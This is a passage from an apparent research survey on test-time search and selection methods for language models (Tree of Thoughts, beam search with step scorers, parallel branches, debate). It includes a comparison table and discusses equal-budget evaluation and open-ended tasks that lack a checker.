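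Li and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, which may explain why its gains without long reasoning seem to contradict Mirzaei. They reported how many tokens each method used but did not make the totals equal, and their main results include no vote over separate chains. Revision may have helped simply because it gave a model that was answering directly a chance to reason. On ARC-Challenge, debate scored slightly below revision and used far more tokens on average, with some debates reaching about 70,000.

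No experiment in this section compares search with voting on a 2026 frontier model at equal budgets. The closest test is Vals AI's comparison of single agents and teams, which reported the cost of each but did not make the costs equal ("Parallel branches in frontier models").

### The nine cases side by side

In all nine cases, computation goes into generating additional text, and some of that text is then selected for use. The cases differ in what is compared and in what makes the selection.

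| Case | Unit of search | Evaluator | Do branches read one another? | Main test tasks | Where gains appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | A step, from one word to a plan | The model's scores or votes | No | Game of 24, writing, crosswords | Game of 24 and crosswords, with GPT-4 |
| Reasoning via Planning | An action and the resulting state | Model probabilities, self-evaluation, comparison with the goal | No | Blocksworld, GSM8K, PrOntoQA | Mostly Blocksworld, with help from a program |
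| Language Agent Tree Search | An action or a whole program | Outside feedback and the model's scores | Yes, through written reflections | HotpotQA, HumanEval, WebShop | HotpotQA, when told which answers were right |
| Beam search with a step scorer | A line of a solution | A trained scorer | No | MATH | Small budgets and fairly hard problems |
| rStar-Math and AlphaProof | A step with code, or a Lean tactic | A trained scorer, plus running code or Lean | No | Competition mathematics, formal proofs | Both, after training on solutions from the search |
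| Stream of Search, o1 and R1 | A passage within one chain | The model itself | Yes, in a single text | Countdown, AIME | Mathematics, after reinforcement learning |
| Parallel branches | A whole attempt or part of a task | Votes, merging, tests or Lean, often undisclosed | In some systems | Olympiad problems, Lean proofs, web applications, Countdown | Large Lean proofs, and Countdown at equal token use |
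| Debate among copies | A whole answer | Usually a vote | Yes | Arithmetic, GSM8K, general knowledge | Models trained to judge other answers |
| Debate before a judge | An argument | A separate judge, usually weaker | Yes, as opponents | Hidden stories, logic, code, mathematics | Debaters or critics that know more than the judge |

Few of the gains in the last column come from comparisons at equal cost. The exceptions include Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 and forking on Countdown. Both tasks are number puzzles in which a program can check any answer.

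### Work without a checker

Most of the test tasks have a short answer or a formal test of success, which makes the experiments possible but also affects which method wins. Voting, the strongest baseline in this section, can't be used to choose among ten essays or ten business plans. Mirzaei points out that self-criticism might do better on such work, because it would be compared with a weaker baseline, such as picking one sample arbitrarily. A critique can also improve a text in many small ways, whereas a revised number is either right or wrong.

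The limited evidence on open-ended work suggests that tree search adds little. Wei and colleagues report that search typically gives only marginal gains over strong ordinary generation when no one can verify the result. In mathematics and programming, they report gains of 10–40% over a single chain generated at temperature zero, but neither comparison used equal budgets. In the Tree of Thoughts writing exercise, which was also open-ended, a few rewrites did at least as well as the search.

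A better test would give tree search, repeated rewriting and best-of-n the same number of tokens, including those used for judging. Readers from outside the team would compare the texts without knowing which method produced each one. If a model also scored the texts, it should not be the model that guided the search.
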